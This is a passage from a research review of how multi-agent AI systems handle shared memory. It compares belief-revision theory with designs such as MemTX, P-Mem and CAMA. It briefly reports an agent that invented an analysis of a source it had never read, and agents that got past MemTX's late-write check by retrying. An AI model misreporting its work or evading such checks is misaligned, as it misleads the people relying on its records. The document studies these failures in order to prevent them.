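The link shows that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. MEMIR also instructs the model to leave out "A said" when writing claims and record only the underlying fact. The speaker is therefore identified only in the linked evidence, which C has to read to notice the doubt.

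On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100, and the best of five other systems scored 40.7. It improved most on questions where the right response is to admit that the conversation doesn't contain the answer (37.5 against 25.0) and on contradictions (32.3 against 20.6), though both scores are low. On another benchmark, LoCoMo, it led on single facts and dates but trailed on questions that combine several facts, with 70.2 against 74.8 for the best system. Neither benchmark directly measures whether a system preserves a speaker's doubts.

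### Restrictions that nobody rechecks

A link to the evidence helps only if an agent follows it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the source records of two before making a decision. According to one memory, a discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. An agent that looked up that memory would see a newer record withdrawing the ban.

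Six models looked up the ban in only 20% of episodes, while picking two memories at random would have found it in 33%. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the same memory, they looked up that memory 67% of the time. When the ban was in place but out of date, 77% of their decisions followed it. All 32 agents that happened to look up the ban followed the newer record they found, compared with two of the other 118.

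Nakayashiki then used one of the two lookups to fetch the record behind the ban. The number of decisions that agreed with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a second scenario, the company had stopped using a cheap supplier because of late deliveries, although the supplier's more recent record was good. The same change raised the number of such decisions there from 38 to 130, and to 146 in a rerun that corrected a mistake in the scenario's dates. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

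This intervention requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date, so it can measure the damage but isn't a usable remedy. Of two simpler changes, showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory didn't lead agents to check the ban more often, but a one-sentence instruction to prioritize memories that restrict one of the options did. In a store with three restrictions, one of them outdated, the instruction raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. Allowing four lookups instead of two also helped, with agents checking the ban in 89% of episodes without the instruction.

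The setup favoured the instruction, because the stores were tiny and the outdated restriction always blocked the most tempting option. In a larger store, agents could follow the instruction but use all their lookups on restrictions that are still valid, and never check an outdated price or delivery date.

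## When two memories conflict, which one should agents believe?

No single rule reliably identifies the true memory, because the newest entry, the best source and the most common claim can each be wrong. The right rule depends on the kind of claim. Agents should trust the latest signed document for a contract date, and usually the latest statement for a customer's taste. When a rule can't settle a conflict, agents do better to keep both entries and mark them as disputed than to guess.

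### Five rules and one contract

Suppose A has recorded in shared memory that the supplier's contract ends on 31 March, and B has recorded that it ends on 30 June. B is right because of the signed amendment. Each rule in the table can pick B's date, but a small change in circumstances would make the same rule pick A's.

| Rule | Why it may pick 30 June | How it can pick 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| The newest entry wins | B wrote after A | Another agent reads the original contract a week later and records its date again |
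| The highest-ranked source wins | The team ranks amendments above the contracts they change | B knows of the amendment only from an email, which ranks below a signed contract |
| The most support wins | Several agents have read the amendment | Three agents have repeated A's entry |
| The source with the best record wins | B has made fewer mistakes about contracts | A has made fewer mistakes but hasn't seen the amendment |
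| A person decides | The manager sees both documents | The manager sees both dates but only the original contract |

Combining the rules helps only if the team decides which comes first. When B's evidence is an email, "newest" gives the right date and "highest-ranked" the wrong one. When another agent rereads the old contract, the reverse is true. For contracts, a sensible order is to rank signed documents first, then choose the most recently signed. This order would still reject the email's date, but the email is reason enough to look for the signed amendment.

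### When a fact was true and when an agent recorded it

"Newest" can refer to valid time, the period when a fact is true in the world, or to transaction time, the period when the database stores it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti) describes a store that keeps both for every version of a memory.

Suppose the companies signed the contract on 1 September and the amendment on 5 December. In January, A, B and a fourth agent, D, write these entries:

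| Entry | When the term took effect | When the agent wrote the entry |
|---|---|---|
| A: ends 31 March | 1 September | 10 January |
| B: ends 30 June | 5 December | 12 January |
| D: ends 31 March | 1 September | 20 January |

D has only just read the original contract. If the store compares the dates in the last column, D's late entry makes the old value current again. If it compares the dates on which the terms took effect, 30 June stays current and D's entry becomes part of the history. Keeping both dates also lets a person find out, long after B's correction, what C could have read on 11 January, which may explain a bad order.

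Valid time has to come from the source, and agents may fail to record it. If D leaves out the signing date and the software fills in the date D wrote the memory, the system will again choose the old value. An unsigned draft can also have a later date than the signed amendment. The memory design MemTX ranks time above source, so it could choose the draft over the amendment.

### The theory of belief revision

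Logicians worked on this problem long before language models existed. The dominant theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an agent's beliefs as a set *K* that includes everything that follows logically from them. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, distinguish three operations:

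- Expansion, *K* + *A*, adds the belief *A* and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *A*, removes *A* without putting anything in its place.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *A*, adds *A* and removes whatever conflicts with it.

If B only suspects that an amendment exists, contraction fits, because the agents stop believing the date is 31 March but adopt no other date. Once B has read the amendment, revision fits. Revision can also be built from the other two operations, as (*K* ÷ ¬*A*) + *A*, where the agent first gives up the belief that *A* is false and then adds *A*.

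AGM sets out postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. Four of them matter most here:

- Success: the new set contains *A*.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing beyond *K* + *A*.
- Vacuity: if *A* doesn't contradict *K*, it contains all of *K* + *A*.
- Consistency: it contains no contradiction, unless *A* contradicts itself.

Inclusion and vacuity express part of the idea of minimal change, which is that an agent should give up no more than the new information requires. Suppose the agents believe that the contract ends on 31 March and that the renewal notice is due 60 days before the end. They then learn that the notice is due on 1 May. They need to give up only one of the two old beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* points out that many different revisions satisfy the AGM postulates, so the postulates don't determine which revision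 to make. The agents also need to rank their beliefs by how reluctant they should be to give each one up, a ranking logicians call entrenchment. If the 60-day term ranks above the end date, the agents drop 31 March and conclude that the contract ends on 30 June.

Authority rules supply rankings of this kind, so the theory can't replace them. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, which is why working systems approximate it or use a very simple logic.

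### When the new information is the unreliable part

The success postulate requires an agent to accept any new information it receives. That is reasonable in the setting that *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) describes, where the new information is certainly correct and only the old beliefs may be wrong or outdated. But it fails for D's late entry, which would change a true date back to a false one. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) explains that any revision that breaks the postulates is irrational under the theory. By that standard, an agent would be irrational to disbelieve an unsigned draft. It is fairer to read AGM as starting after someone has decided to trust the new information.

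Non-prioritised revision drops the assumption that new information takes priority. Its main forms differ in what they do with a doubtful newcomer:

- Credibility-limited revision accepts new information only if it belongs to a set of credible claims, and otherwise leaves the beliefs as they were. The source-type rule for admitting claims to memory works in much the same way.
- Screened revision protects a core of beliefs and refuses anything that contradicts it, like the gate that Lam and colleagues propose.
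- Semi-revision adds the newcomer and then removes the contradiction, treating old and new beliefs alike, so the newcomer may be what goes.
- Selective revision accepts only part of the new information. If a supplier writes that the contract runs to 30 June and that prices have risen by 5%, the agents might accept the date, for which they have a signed page, and leave out the price.

These methods can reject D's entry, but each requires judging what is credible or what belongs in the core. If that judgement is wrong, they reject true corrections.

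### A versioned store built on AGM

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM to Kumiho, a memory system in which agents never overwrite anything. Each memory is an item with a series of permanent versions, and a movable tag marks the current one. To revise an item, the system saves a new version, links it to the version it supersedes and moves the tag. For a contraction, it removes the tag and marks the item as deprecated. Ordinary searches cover only tagged versions of active items, so agents don't come across old values by accident, but people can still look them up.

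Kumiho satisfies the success postulate because the tag moves to whatever the agent has just written. It therefore shares AGM's weakness, and D's late entry would become the current version.

Kumiho leaves the hardest step to the agent, which has to notice the conflict and choose the item to revise. Its logic treats stored facts as independent, so "the contract ends on 31 March" and "the contract ends on 30 June" don't count as a contradiction. One replaces the other only if the agent files both under the same item. If the agent creates a new item called "supplier amendment" for the second date, both dates stay current.

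This independence undermines one of Park's proofs. Vacuity requires an agent to keep every old belief when the new one contradicts nothing. In Kumiho's logic, 30 June contradicts nothing, so the store should keep 31 March as current too. Park's proof assumes that the tag doesn't move in this case, but the definition of revision always moves it. Moving the tag is sensible, but the formal account doesn't describe it.

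Contraction has a similar gap. If one version holds both the end date and the payment terms, withdrawing the date also hides the payment terms, which is more than minimal change allows. Storing one fact per item avoids this. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests of the postulates, but those tests cover only particular cases, so they don't fix the general proof.

Park leaves two further AGM postulates open because they depend on a ranking of beliefs, and suggests that the ranking might differ by type of belief. Agents would rank preferences by recency, facts by the amount of supporting evidence, and inferences by confidence score. This is more promising than one ranking for everything, though the count of supporting evidence would need to exclude copies.

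### MemClaw: a contradiction that looks like a duplicate

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested how their own live memory service, MemClaw, handles contradictions. They wrote two conflicting values for each of 100 facts, once in sequence and once simultaneously, for a total of 200 conflicting pairs.

MemClaw admitted both entries in 90 pairs, and in all 90 it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries as duplicates, so more than half of the pairs were missing at least one entry. It detected 98 contradictions in total. Eight of these came from pairs with a rejected entry, where the admitted entry contradicted one from the other pair about the same fact.

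The problem is the order of the checks. Before saving an entry, MemClaw compares its wording with existing entries and rejects close matches. It checks whether two entries give different values for the same property only after saving. "The contract ends on 31 March" and "The contract ends on 30 June" are nearly identical sentences, so the first check can reject B's correction before the second check runs. The store then keeps the false date and has no record of a conflict.

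It is unclear how often this would happen in normal use. Many of the refused entries were exact duplicates caused by repetitive wording in the test, and the service refused first entries about as often as second ones. For entries that name their subject, property and value separately, Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction check first or requiring a closer match before refusing them.

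An earlier version of the test found no contradictions because it read the result before the service had finished checking, and because it used a property that the service didn't treat as having a single value. The second mistake could affect any memory store. A contract has one end date but may have several contacts, and software that doesn't distinguish between these kinds of property will miss conflicts or report false ones.

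The perfect score on the 90 pairs shows that MemClaw applies "newest wins" reliably, but the newest entry could still be false. When two agents write at the same moment, the entry that arrives last wins. Ranking sources requires a record of who wrote each entry, and MemClaw correctly traced all 50 test chains of four entries back to their writers. It did worse at controlling access, because an agent could fetch another group's entry by its identifier without permission. After a fix the next day, all 36 repeat attempts failed. Margalit and colleagues tested only their own service.

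### CAMA: counting sources instead of entries

When agents repeat one another, a majority of memories may rest on a single document. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAMA, a system that tries to count the sources behind the memories. It retrieves ten memories, and a trained model estimates how strongly each one belongs to each of up to six underlying sources. The model uses recorded links between memories but doesn't rely on them alone, because two memories from the same document may offer separate evidence on one question and the same evidence on another.

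CAMA then averages the support within each source, so a repeated claim gains nothing. If *p*ⱼ is source *j*'s share of the evidence, the effective number of sources is

1 / Σ*p*ⱼ².

Suppose the store holds A's entry, three restatements of it and B's entry. A majority vote gives 31 March by four to one. If CAMA groups the entries correctly, each of the two sources has a share of 0.5. The effective number of sources is then 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and the vote is tied at one each. CAMA can break the tie with a reliability weight, which is based on the type of source, the writer's past record and whether the writer observed the fact directly. It can also look for more evidence, up to three times, by rewording its search or by following an entry back to the one it came from.

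Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on benchmark questions to which they had added paraphrases and summaries of existing memories. On one benchmark, CAMA answered 71.2% of cases correctly where copies outnumbered the evidence for the right answer. Majority voting was correct in 33.5% of these cases, and the best competing method, in which several agents debate conflicting evidence, was correct in 60.7%. CAMA's accuracy fell to 48.2% without the grouping step. It was 63.4% when the grouping was done without the recorded links, so CAMA can partly make up for missing provenance.

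These figures cover only cases in which the minority was right, so a system that distrusts majorities would score well on them. However, CAMA also had the best overall scores on the same benchmarks. CAMA used 14,600 tokens per question, compared with 3,200 for ordinary retrieval and 28,900 for the debate system.

### Σ-Mem: a record of who is right about what

Instead of judging entries, a system can judge the agents that write them. Σ-Mem, from Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keeps a score for each agent that depends on the type of question. After each question, the system learns from outside which agents were right. For questions of one type, and leaving out a scaling factor, the update is

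new score = *γ* × old score ± 1,

with plus for a right answer and minus for a wrong one. The factor *γ*, which is below 1, makes old results fade. Results on similar questions also count, but less. If *γ* is 0.9, an agent that has read five contracts correctly has a score of about 4.1, and one mistake lowers it to about 2.7. One bad day therefore doesn't ruin a good agent's standing, but the system is also slow to notice that an agent has become unreliable. A second record tracks which agents tend to be right or wrong together, and using it usually improved the results a little.

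The experiments used the scores to choose among three models' answers, so using them to rank stored memories goes beyond what they tested. On subjects outside the training data, votes weighted by the scores were right about 61% of the time, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary majority and 57.5% for the best single model. The advantage was larger in tests where the most reliable model changed. In the most extreme of these tests, Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of a small model that chose among the answers from 46.2% to 71.1%, and that of the strongest model in that role from 71.0% to 77.0%.

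When the history was evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, Σ-Mem made four of the five choosing models worse, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Feng and colleagues describe this as a faithful record of ambiguous evidence, which may be true, but those teams would have done better without the record. Σ-Mem also depends on feedback about who was right. Its accuracy rose with the share of questions that received feedback, but a purchasing team may get none until the supplier queries an order.

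### Memory of Memory: tracking what currently holds

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, start from the question of when a system should settle a conflict. Many systems store everything and leave the reader to work out the current value, while others overwrite the old value and can't recover from a mistake. Their design, P-Mem, sets the current value when an entry arrives and keeps the value it displaces. A language model chooses among these operations:

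- Accept makes the new value current and marks the old one as superseded.
- Reject makes the new value current and marks the old one as having been wrong.
- Contest keeps the old value in place for now, marks it as disputed and stores the new one as an alternative.
- Resolve settles a dispute in favour of one value.
- Revoke withdraws the current value and restores the one before it.

If the new entry only confirms the current value, the system adds it as further support. Since the amendment already existed when A wrote, the right operation for B's date is "reject". If B had only an email, "contest" would fit better, and C would see 31 March with a warning.

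Settling the value early helps most when a fact changes repeatedly. Qin and Lu had a model report an object's current location after one to eight changes, with 140 cases for each number of changes. The table shows how often the model was right.

| Changes to the fact | P-Mem | Reading the stored entries | Reading entries labelled with their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
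| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% |

The readers nearly always had the relevant entries but couldn't put them in order. When they received the entries already sorted, they scored 94.3% even after eight changes. A team could get much of the benefit by sorting what it retrieves, without adopting a new memory system.

Another test gave two conflicting reports of an object's location, with nothing to show which was better, and later provided evidence that settled the conflict. P-Mem marked every conflict as disputed and, after the evidence arrived, answered correctly in 97.9% of cases. A model reading the raw entries detected 96.4% of the conflicts but answered correctly in only 57.1% of cases after the evidence arrived.

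P-Mem did much worse on ordinary conversation, where people mention changes in passing. When it relied only on its current values, it gave an outdated answer to 33.3% of questions about changed facts. Using a larger model to extract facts cut this to 20.4%. The extraction model often gave one property several names, so an old value could survive under another name, as could happen in Kumiho if an amendment were misfiled. Another version retrieves the original messages and drops those P-Mem has marked as superseded. Dropping them lowered outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but overall accuracy on these questions fell from 69.2% to 65.4% because the dropped messages were sometimes still needed.

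In all these tests, updates arrived in the order they happened. Qin and Lu leave late reports, backdated reports and differences in source authority to future work, so the results don't show what P-Mem would do with D's entry.

### RegimeCouncil: one outdated fact or a wider change

Sometimes agents learn that a memory has misled them before anyone supplies the right value. They then have to decide how far to spread the doubt. If C finds that one price from a supplier is out of date, the other stored prices may be fine, or the supplier may have changed its whole price list. RegimeCouncil, from Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, decides this from recent results:

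1. After each task, the system compares how well the agent did with the memory and how well it would have done without it.
2. A local rule looks only at the latest result for the same fact. It recommends using the memory if it helped last time.
3. A global rule adds up the last 32 results for all facts. It recommends using the memory if the total is positive.
4. If the two disagree, the system follows the local rule, unless the global rule would have done better over the last eight results.

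Kang and colleagues removed dates from the stored memories so agents couldn't spot an outdated one by reading it. In the main tests, the local rule did better on one sequence of changes and the global rule did better on the other. RegimeCouncil beat the better rule on both sequences, by 5.2 to 7.3 points on questions where the two rules disagreed and by 2.0 to 2.3 points overall. With facts that had changed at real historical dates, it gained 7.2 to 18.1 points on questions where the rules disagreed.

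The choice between the rules matters most when many facts go out of date together. In one such test, RegimeCouncil scored 94.2% on the disputed questions, while a simpler system scored 66.3%. The simpler system used the global rule only for facts with no clear result of their own, so it kept trusting any fact that had worked last time.

Slow feedback hurts the standard version, which withholds a memory until results show that the memory helps. With 16 facts, its 5.8-point advantage became a 1.2-point deficit when results arrived eight tasks late, and a 24.4-point deficit when they arrived 96 tasks late. A variant that uses the global rule when a fact has no clear result stayed 6.2 points ahead even at the longest delay. Neither version can supply a replacement for a memory it withholds. C might learn to stop relying on 31 March, but a model without the memory cannot know when a private contract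 ends.

### How the four designs would treat the contract

The designs solve different parts of the problem, as the purchasing example shows. Suppose A writes 31 March, three agents repeat it, and B then writes 30 June.

| Design | What it relies on | Likely result | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | The number of separate sources | A tie, broken by reliability or a further search | Two independent documents that are both older than the amendment |
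| Σ-Mem | Each agent's past results on similar questions | The date from the agent with the better record | A's good record with other contracts |
| P-Mem | The order of arrival and a model's choice of operation | 30 June, or a marked dispute | D's late reading of the old contract |
| RegimeCouncil | Whether memory has helped recently | No choice of date, only a decision to use memory or withhold it | A lack of feedback before C places its orders |

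A team could combine these methods, for instance by having P-Mem mark the dispute and CAMA look for the sources behind each side. Nobody has tested that combination in the studies described here. The reliability record and RegimeCouncil suit teams that make many similar decisions and soon learn the results. For a single contract, tracing each entry to its document is more useful, because the two documents and their dates settle the question.

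### Is authority a matter of governance?

Cuadros and colleagues argue that choosing which memories prevail is a question of governance, meaning that somebody has to decide what the team's memory should favour. They describe four ways of choosing: a system can keep whatever agents write, apply written principles automatically, let tests or scores decide, or ask a person to approve each entry. Keeping everything is easy but preserves errors. Written principles don't cover what their writers left out, and scores favour whatever is easy to measure. People can judge qualities that have no score, but they are slow and have their own biases. Cuadros and colleagues don't rank the four, because a team may want different things from different kinds of memory.

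Belief revision theory supports part of this argument. AGM requires a ranking of beliefs but can't provide one, and Park's three candidates for that ranking (recency, support and confidence) would order the same facts differently. Whether a supplier's email is enough to change a contract date also depends on how much risk the company will accept, which a benchmark can't determine.

But governance alone can't settle which memory to believe, because some rules give true answers more often than others. Majority voting did badly when agents had copied one another, and a team's sincere support for the rule wouldn't change that. A person can decide that signed documents come first and then measure how often that rule gives the wrong date.

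The direct evidence for human approval is thin. Cuadros and colleagues describe one working system with 12 recorded events and eight approved principles. Before it had any approval process, three plausible but false entries stayed in its memory until an audit. After the process began, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it had not read, so the operator added a rule that agents should abstain in such cases. The researchers present these incidents as illustrations and do not claim to prove that human approval works better than the alternatives.

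They also recommend keeping rejected and superseded entries, with a record of who approved each change and on what evidence. This helps under any of the rules because a team that finds it has trusted the wrong source can look up its other decisions that relied on that source.

Asking a person about every conflict would soon create a backlog. It is more practical for people to set the order of the rules for each type of claim, let software apply them, and review only the disputes the rules don't resolve. Cuadros and colleagues leave open what should happen when the people in charge disagree. If the purchasing department accepts a supplier's email as proof of an extension and the legal department doesn't, the two have to agree on a rule before any memory system can apply it.

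## How can a false memory be withdrawn along with what was built on it?

A system can withdraw a false memory and the entries built on it if agents linked each entry to what it relied on when they wrote it. Software can then follow the links from the false entry and remove everything that depends on it, unless it has other support. Without the links, a team has to either leave errors in the store or restore an earlier state, which also discards good work done since then. Neither method can undo actions already taken outside the store, such as sending an email.

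### What one wrong date leaves behind

Suppose B corrects the supplier's end date in shared memory from 31 March to 30 June. By then, the old date has already had consequences:

| Entry or action | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| C's spring plan to buy from a more expensive supplier | The 31 March date and the other supplier's price list |
| A summary telling the manager that spring costs will rise | The spring plan |
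| An order sent to the more expensive supplier | The spring plan |
| A task to get a quote from a backup supplier | Either the 31 March date or a company rule that requires a backup quote every year |

Correcting the date doesn't change the summary, the plan, the order or the task. The summary doesn't mention 31 March, so a search for the old date wouldn't find it. The plan and the summary should be withdrawn, and somebody should try to cancel the order. The task should stay, because the company rule is reason enough for it.

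*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents act on memories whose basis no longer holds. In simulated histories, an agent checked items such as software libraries before publishing them and remembered the results. A library passed only if everything it depended on passed. Later, the user might mention that a signing key was no longer valid, without naming the libraries that relied on it. An agent whose memory held only separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe, although its records had been true when it wrote them. The rate was 55% for items one step from the failure and 71% for those three or more steps away. When the agent was given its entire memory store to read, it still published 25% of the unsafe items.

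### Truth maintenance

Truth maintenance solves this problem by storing reasons along with beliefs. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Jon Doyle's 1979 system, in which each belief has one or more justifications. A justification can list both beliefs that the system must hold and beliefs that it must not hold. For example, A's entry that the contract ends on 31 March could have a justification that is satisfied if A read that date in the contract and no amendment is on record. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise.

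When B records the amendment, the system rechecks everything that depended on its absence:

1. The justification for 31 March fails, so the date goes out.
2. The spring plan needed that date, so it goes out too.
3. The summary needed the plan and also goes out.
4. The backup task loses one justification but keeps the company rule, so it stays in.

"Out" means the system has no reason to hold a belief, which is different from believing the opposite. The system also does not count circular support. Otherwise, if the plan and the summary cited each other, both could stay "in" after the date was withdrawn. AGM contraction, by contrast, removes a belief without using any record of why the agent held it.

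De Kleer's own system labels each belief with the sets of basic assumptions that are enough to support it. Write *d* for the assumption that the date A read still applies, *p* for the price list and *r* for the company rule. The labels are then:

| Belief | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The contract ends on 31 March | {*d*} |
| Spring plan | {*d*, *p*} |
| Summary | {*d*, *p*} |
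| Backup task | {*d*} or {*r*} |

To withdraw *d*, the system crosses out every set that contains it. Only the backup task has a set left.

These labels also let the system keep contradictory beliefs. It records that two assumptions can't both hold, then rules out only the conclusions that need both. Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time, whereas de Kleer's could hold a plan for each end date while the team waits for someone to confirm the amendment. This requires extra bookkeeping because *n* assumptions can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways, although the system stores only the smallest sets that support each belief.

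### Where the links come from

In these older systems, the program that made an inference also reported its justification. A language model can write "buy elsewhere from April" without including the reason, so agent memory systems need another way to link a conclusion to the memories it was based on.

In Tether, a design that Wang, Wu and colleagues propose, an agent that saves the result of a check also lists the exact versions of the items the result relied on. Before an agent reads the result again, software follows these links through the whole store. If any item the result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and can repeat the check. When the test histories stated each dependency alongside the check, Tether cut unsafe publications from 62% to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Tether missed more links when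 the dependency came up in a different session, and unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

StateGraph, presented by Wang, Zhao and colleagues in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), reconstructs the links afterwards. It picks out pairs of entries that may be related and uses a model to judge whether the later one would still hold if the earlier one failed and everything else stayed the same. This separates entries that depend on an earlier one from those that only share its topic. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a travel itinerary: a later conversation about trains doesn't affect it, but a change of destination may.

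StateGraph withdraws an entry only if that entry strictly depended on the failed one and has no other support. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, its rate of wrongful withdrawals was 5.2%. The rate rose to 21.0% when it ignored other support, and to 25.0% when it withdrew every entry it could reach from the failed one. Its links between entries were far from complete, with an F1 score of 61.7% against the true links. The same model proposes and checks the links, so it can make the same mistake twice.

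Even perfect links may not change many answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supplied the correct links for 100 cases with 300 questions. The system gave 3 wrong answers when it followed the links and 11 when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A model can also write the links in de Kleer's form, as alternative sets of evidence. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested this on a store built from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. To check a link record, Choudhary deleted the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The records were right for 68% of decisions that two names meant the same thing, but for only 33% of summaries, of which there were just six. Ten further random deletions, with 109 summaries, gave an error rate of 41%.

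In nearly all the errors, the software kept a summary that should have been removed. The model had listed evidence for individual sentences, and the software treated each set of evidence as enough to support the whole summary. Asking for separate evidence for every sentence raised agreement to 100% for the retractions and 88% for another kind of deletion. C's summary for the manager would also need separate evidence for each sentence if it covered another topic, such as warehouse rent.

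Before any cleanup, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that had lost its support. Deleting only the facts taken directly from retracted papers reduced this to 28.0%. Following the links reduced it to 0.8%, and also removing every affected summary reduced it to 0.4%. These figures count an item as supported if the model would produce it again, so something the model learned in training can count as supported even if no source for it survives.

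### How MemTX admits and withdraws an entry

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines withdrawal with limits on what agents may do while entries are still unsettled. The software sits between the agents and their shared memory, and separates recording an entry from accepting it as a belief.

An entry normally moves through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. A tentative entry is a draft, and by default other agents see an entry only once it is committed. An entry can also be "quarantined" if it has failed a check but may be reconsidered, "superseded" if a newer value has replaced it, or "revoked" if it has been permanently withdrawn.

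Agents work in transactions. Each transaction begins with a snapshot of the entries the agent can see at that moment. When the agent tries to commit a draft, MemTX runs four checks:

1. Evidence: the writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of at least 0.9, as user input does.
2. Validity: the current time must fall within the period the entry covers.
3. Conflict: MemTX looks for a different value for the same property. If the two values cover different periods, both can stay. If the rival value entered the store after the agent's snapshot, MemTX refuses the draft as a stale late write. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person.
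4. Dependencies: nothing the draft derives from, directly or indirectly, may be awaiting withdrawal.

The conflict check tests whether a write is late before it compares authority, so an agent with a trusted source can't overwrite a correction it never saw. This order can also block a true correction. If B takes its snapshot before A commits 31 March, MemTX rejects B's 30 June as late, even though B's date comes from an amendment, which outranks the original contract. B has to start again with a new snapshot.

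MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and emails, while any draft outside the agent's snapshot, including any of the agent's own, is unsettled. For transactions marked as having effects outside the system, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe entry, though that entry needn't relate to the action. The block doesn't check whether settled entries are true, so C can send the order once A's date is committed, even if it is wrong.

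When an agent revokes an entry, MemTX follows the recorded links to all its descendants and treats each according to its type:

| Type of descendant | What MemTX does | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it | The spring plan and the backup task |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until an agent rebuilds it from what remains | The manager's summary |
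| Reversible action | Logs that someone must undo it | The order, if the supplier allows cancellation |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as a leaked effect | The order, if it is final |

MemTX revokes the backup task even though the company rule also supports it, because its repair rule makes no exception for anything with a second support. This is simpler and safer than judging whether the company rule is enough on its own, but an agent then has to work out the task again from that rule.

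### How well MemTX did in its own tests

Li and colleagues built the test suite for this protocol because no existing benchmark covered the failures the protocol targets. The main set has 60 traps and 30 controls, spread evenly over six kinds of failure, including late writes, polluted tool results and incomplete withdrawals. The controls are legitimate tasks, so a system that refuses everything does badly. A harder set of 40 traps and 16 controls combines several failures in one case.

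The team ran the same tests on eight other memory systems, using the same five models. Five were the team's reimplementations of published designs, and three were versions of those with one MemTX feature added. The table shows the share of cases each system handled correctly.

| Model | Main set: MemTX | Main set: best rival | Harder set: MemTX | Harder set: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
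| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

MemTX did best in every test except the main set with GPT-5.5, where the difference was two cases out of 90. The best of the other systems was usually a version of Cordon with MemTX's cascading withdrawal added. Cordon groups tool actions into transactions.

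These margins are hard to generalize to ordinary work, because each family of traps in the harder set is designed to require one part of MemTX, and a rival system without that part can't pass. The results show that the parts work, but not how often a real team would need them.

In a separate test, the researchers used each system's committed entries to decide 24 refunds. MemTX never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the other systems did in 13–50% of episodes. With GPT-5.5, MemTX completed all 24 episodes correctly. The version of Cordon that had matched it on the main set completed half and caused harm in a quarter.

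On the main set, removing any one of three parts lowered the score by about 11 points: the conflict check, cascading withdrawal, or the rule that private information stays private in anything derived from it. Removing the block on irreversible actions made no visible difference there, but the block was essential for one family in the harder set.

Repair by type scored the same as revoking every descendant, but revoking them all lost the record of which actions needed undoing. The dependency check made no measurable difference either, probably because the conflict check already catches a draft whose direct parent has been revoked. Removing the evidence or validity check didn't change success rates, though the team tested this only in scripted runs without a model. Of the four checks before commitment, only the conflict check clearly helped in these tests.

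Li and colleagues also used a program to check a small version of the protocol, with four entries and three simultaneous transactions, for up to ten steps. It examined 5,530,160 states and found no violation of the rules for blocking actions and withdrawing descendants. Earlier verification had exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction failed to withdraw everything derived from it. This kind of check shows that MemTX withdraws every recorded descendant, but it can't show that agents record every descendant.

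One of the two remaining weaknesses appeared in a family of traps where an agent copies private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. Every system failed all of these cases with every model.

The other weakness is that an agent can retry after MemTX refuses a late write. The retry uses a new snapshot that includes the rival entry, so the write no longer counts as late and the outcome depends on authority. With three of the five models, agents got past the lateness check this way under every system. Banning retries wouldn't work, because B needs one to correct A's date.

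### MemTxn: restoring an earlier state

MemTxn, which has a confusingly similar name, takes a different approach. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, restore all the current values at once instead of tracing what a faulty write affected. Like Kumiho, MemTxn keeps every version of an entry. A map shows which versions are current, and recovery works on that map:

1. Before an update, MemTxn saves a copy of the map.
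2. It performs the update, then closes and reopens the database, so that only lasting faults count.
3. If a separate detector reports a problem, MemTxn checks whether the map is wrong or the records are inconsistent.
4. If so, it restores the saved map, marks the displaced versions as rolled back, and reopens the database to check the result.

This helps when a write fails partway through. Suppose an update to the contract changes the end date, the renewal deadline and the supplier's status, but fails after the first two. Undoing only the end date would leave a mixture of old and new values. MemTxn can repair this without knowing which values the update changed.

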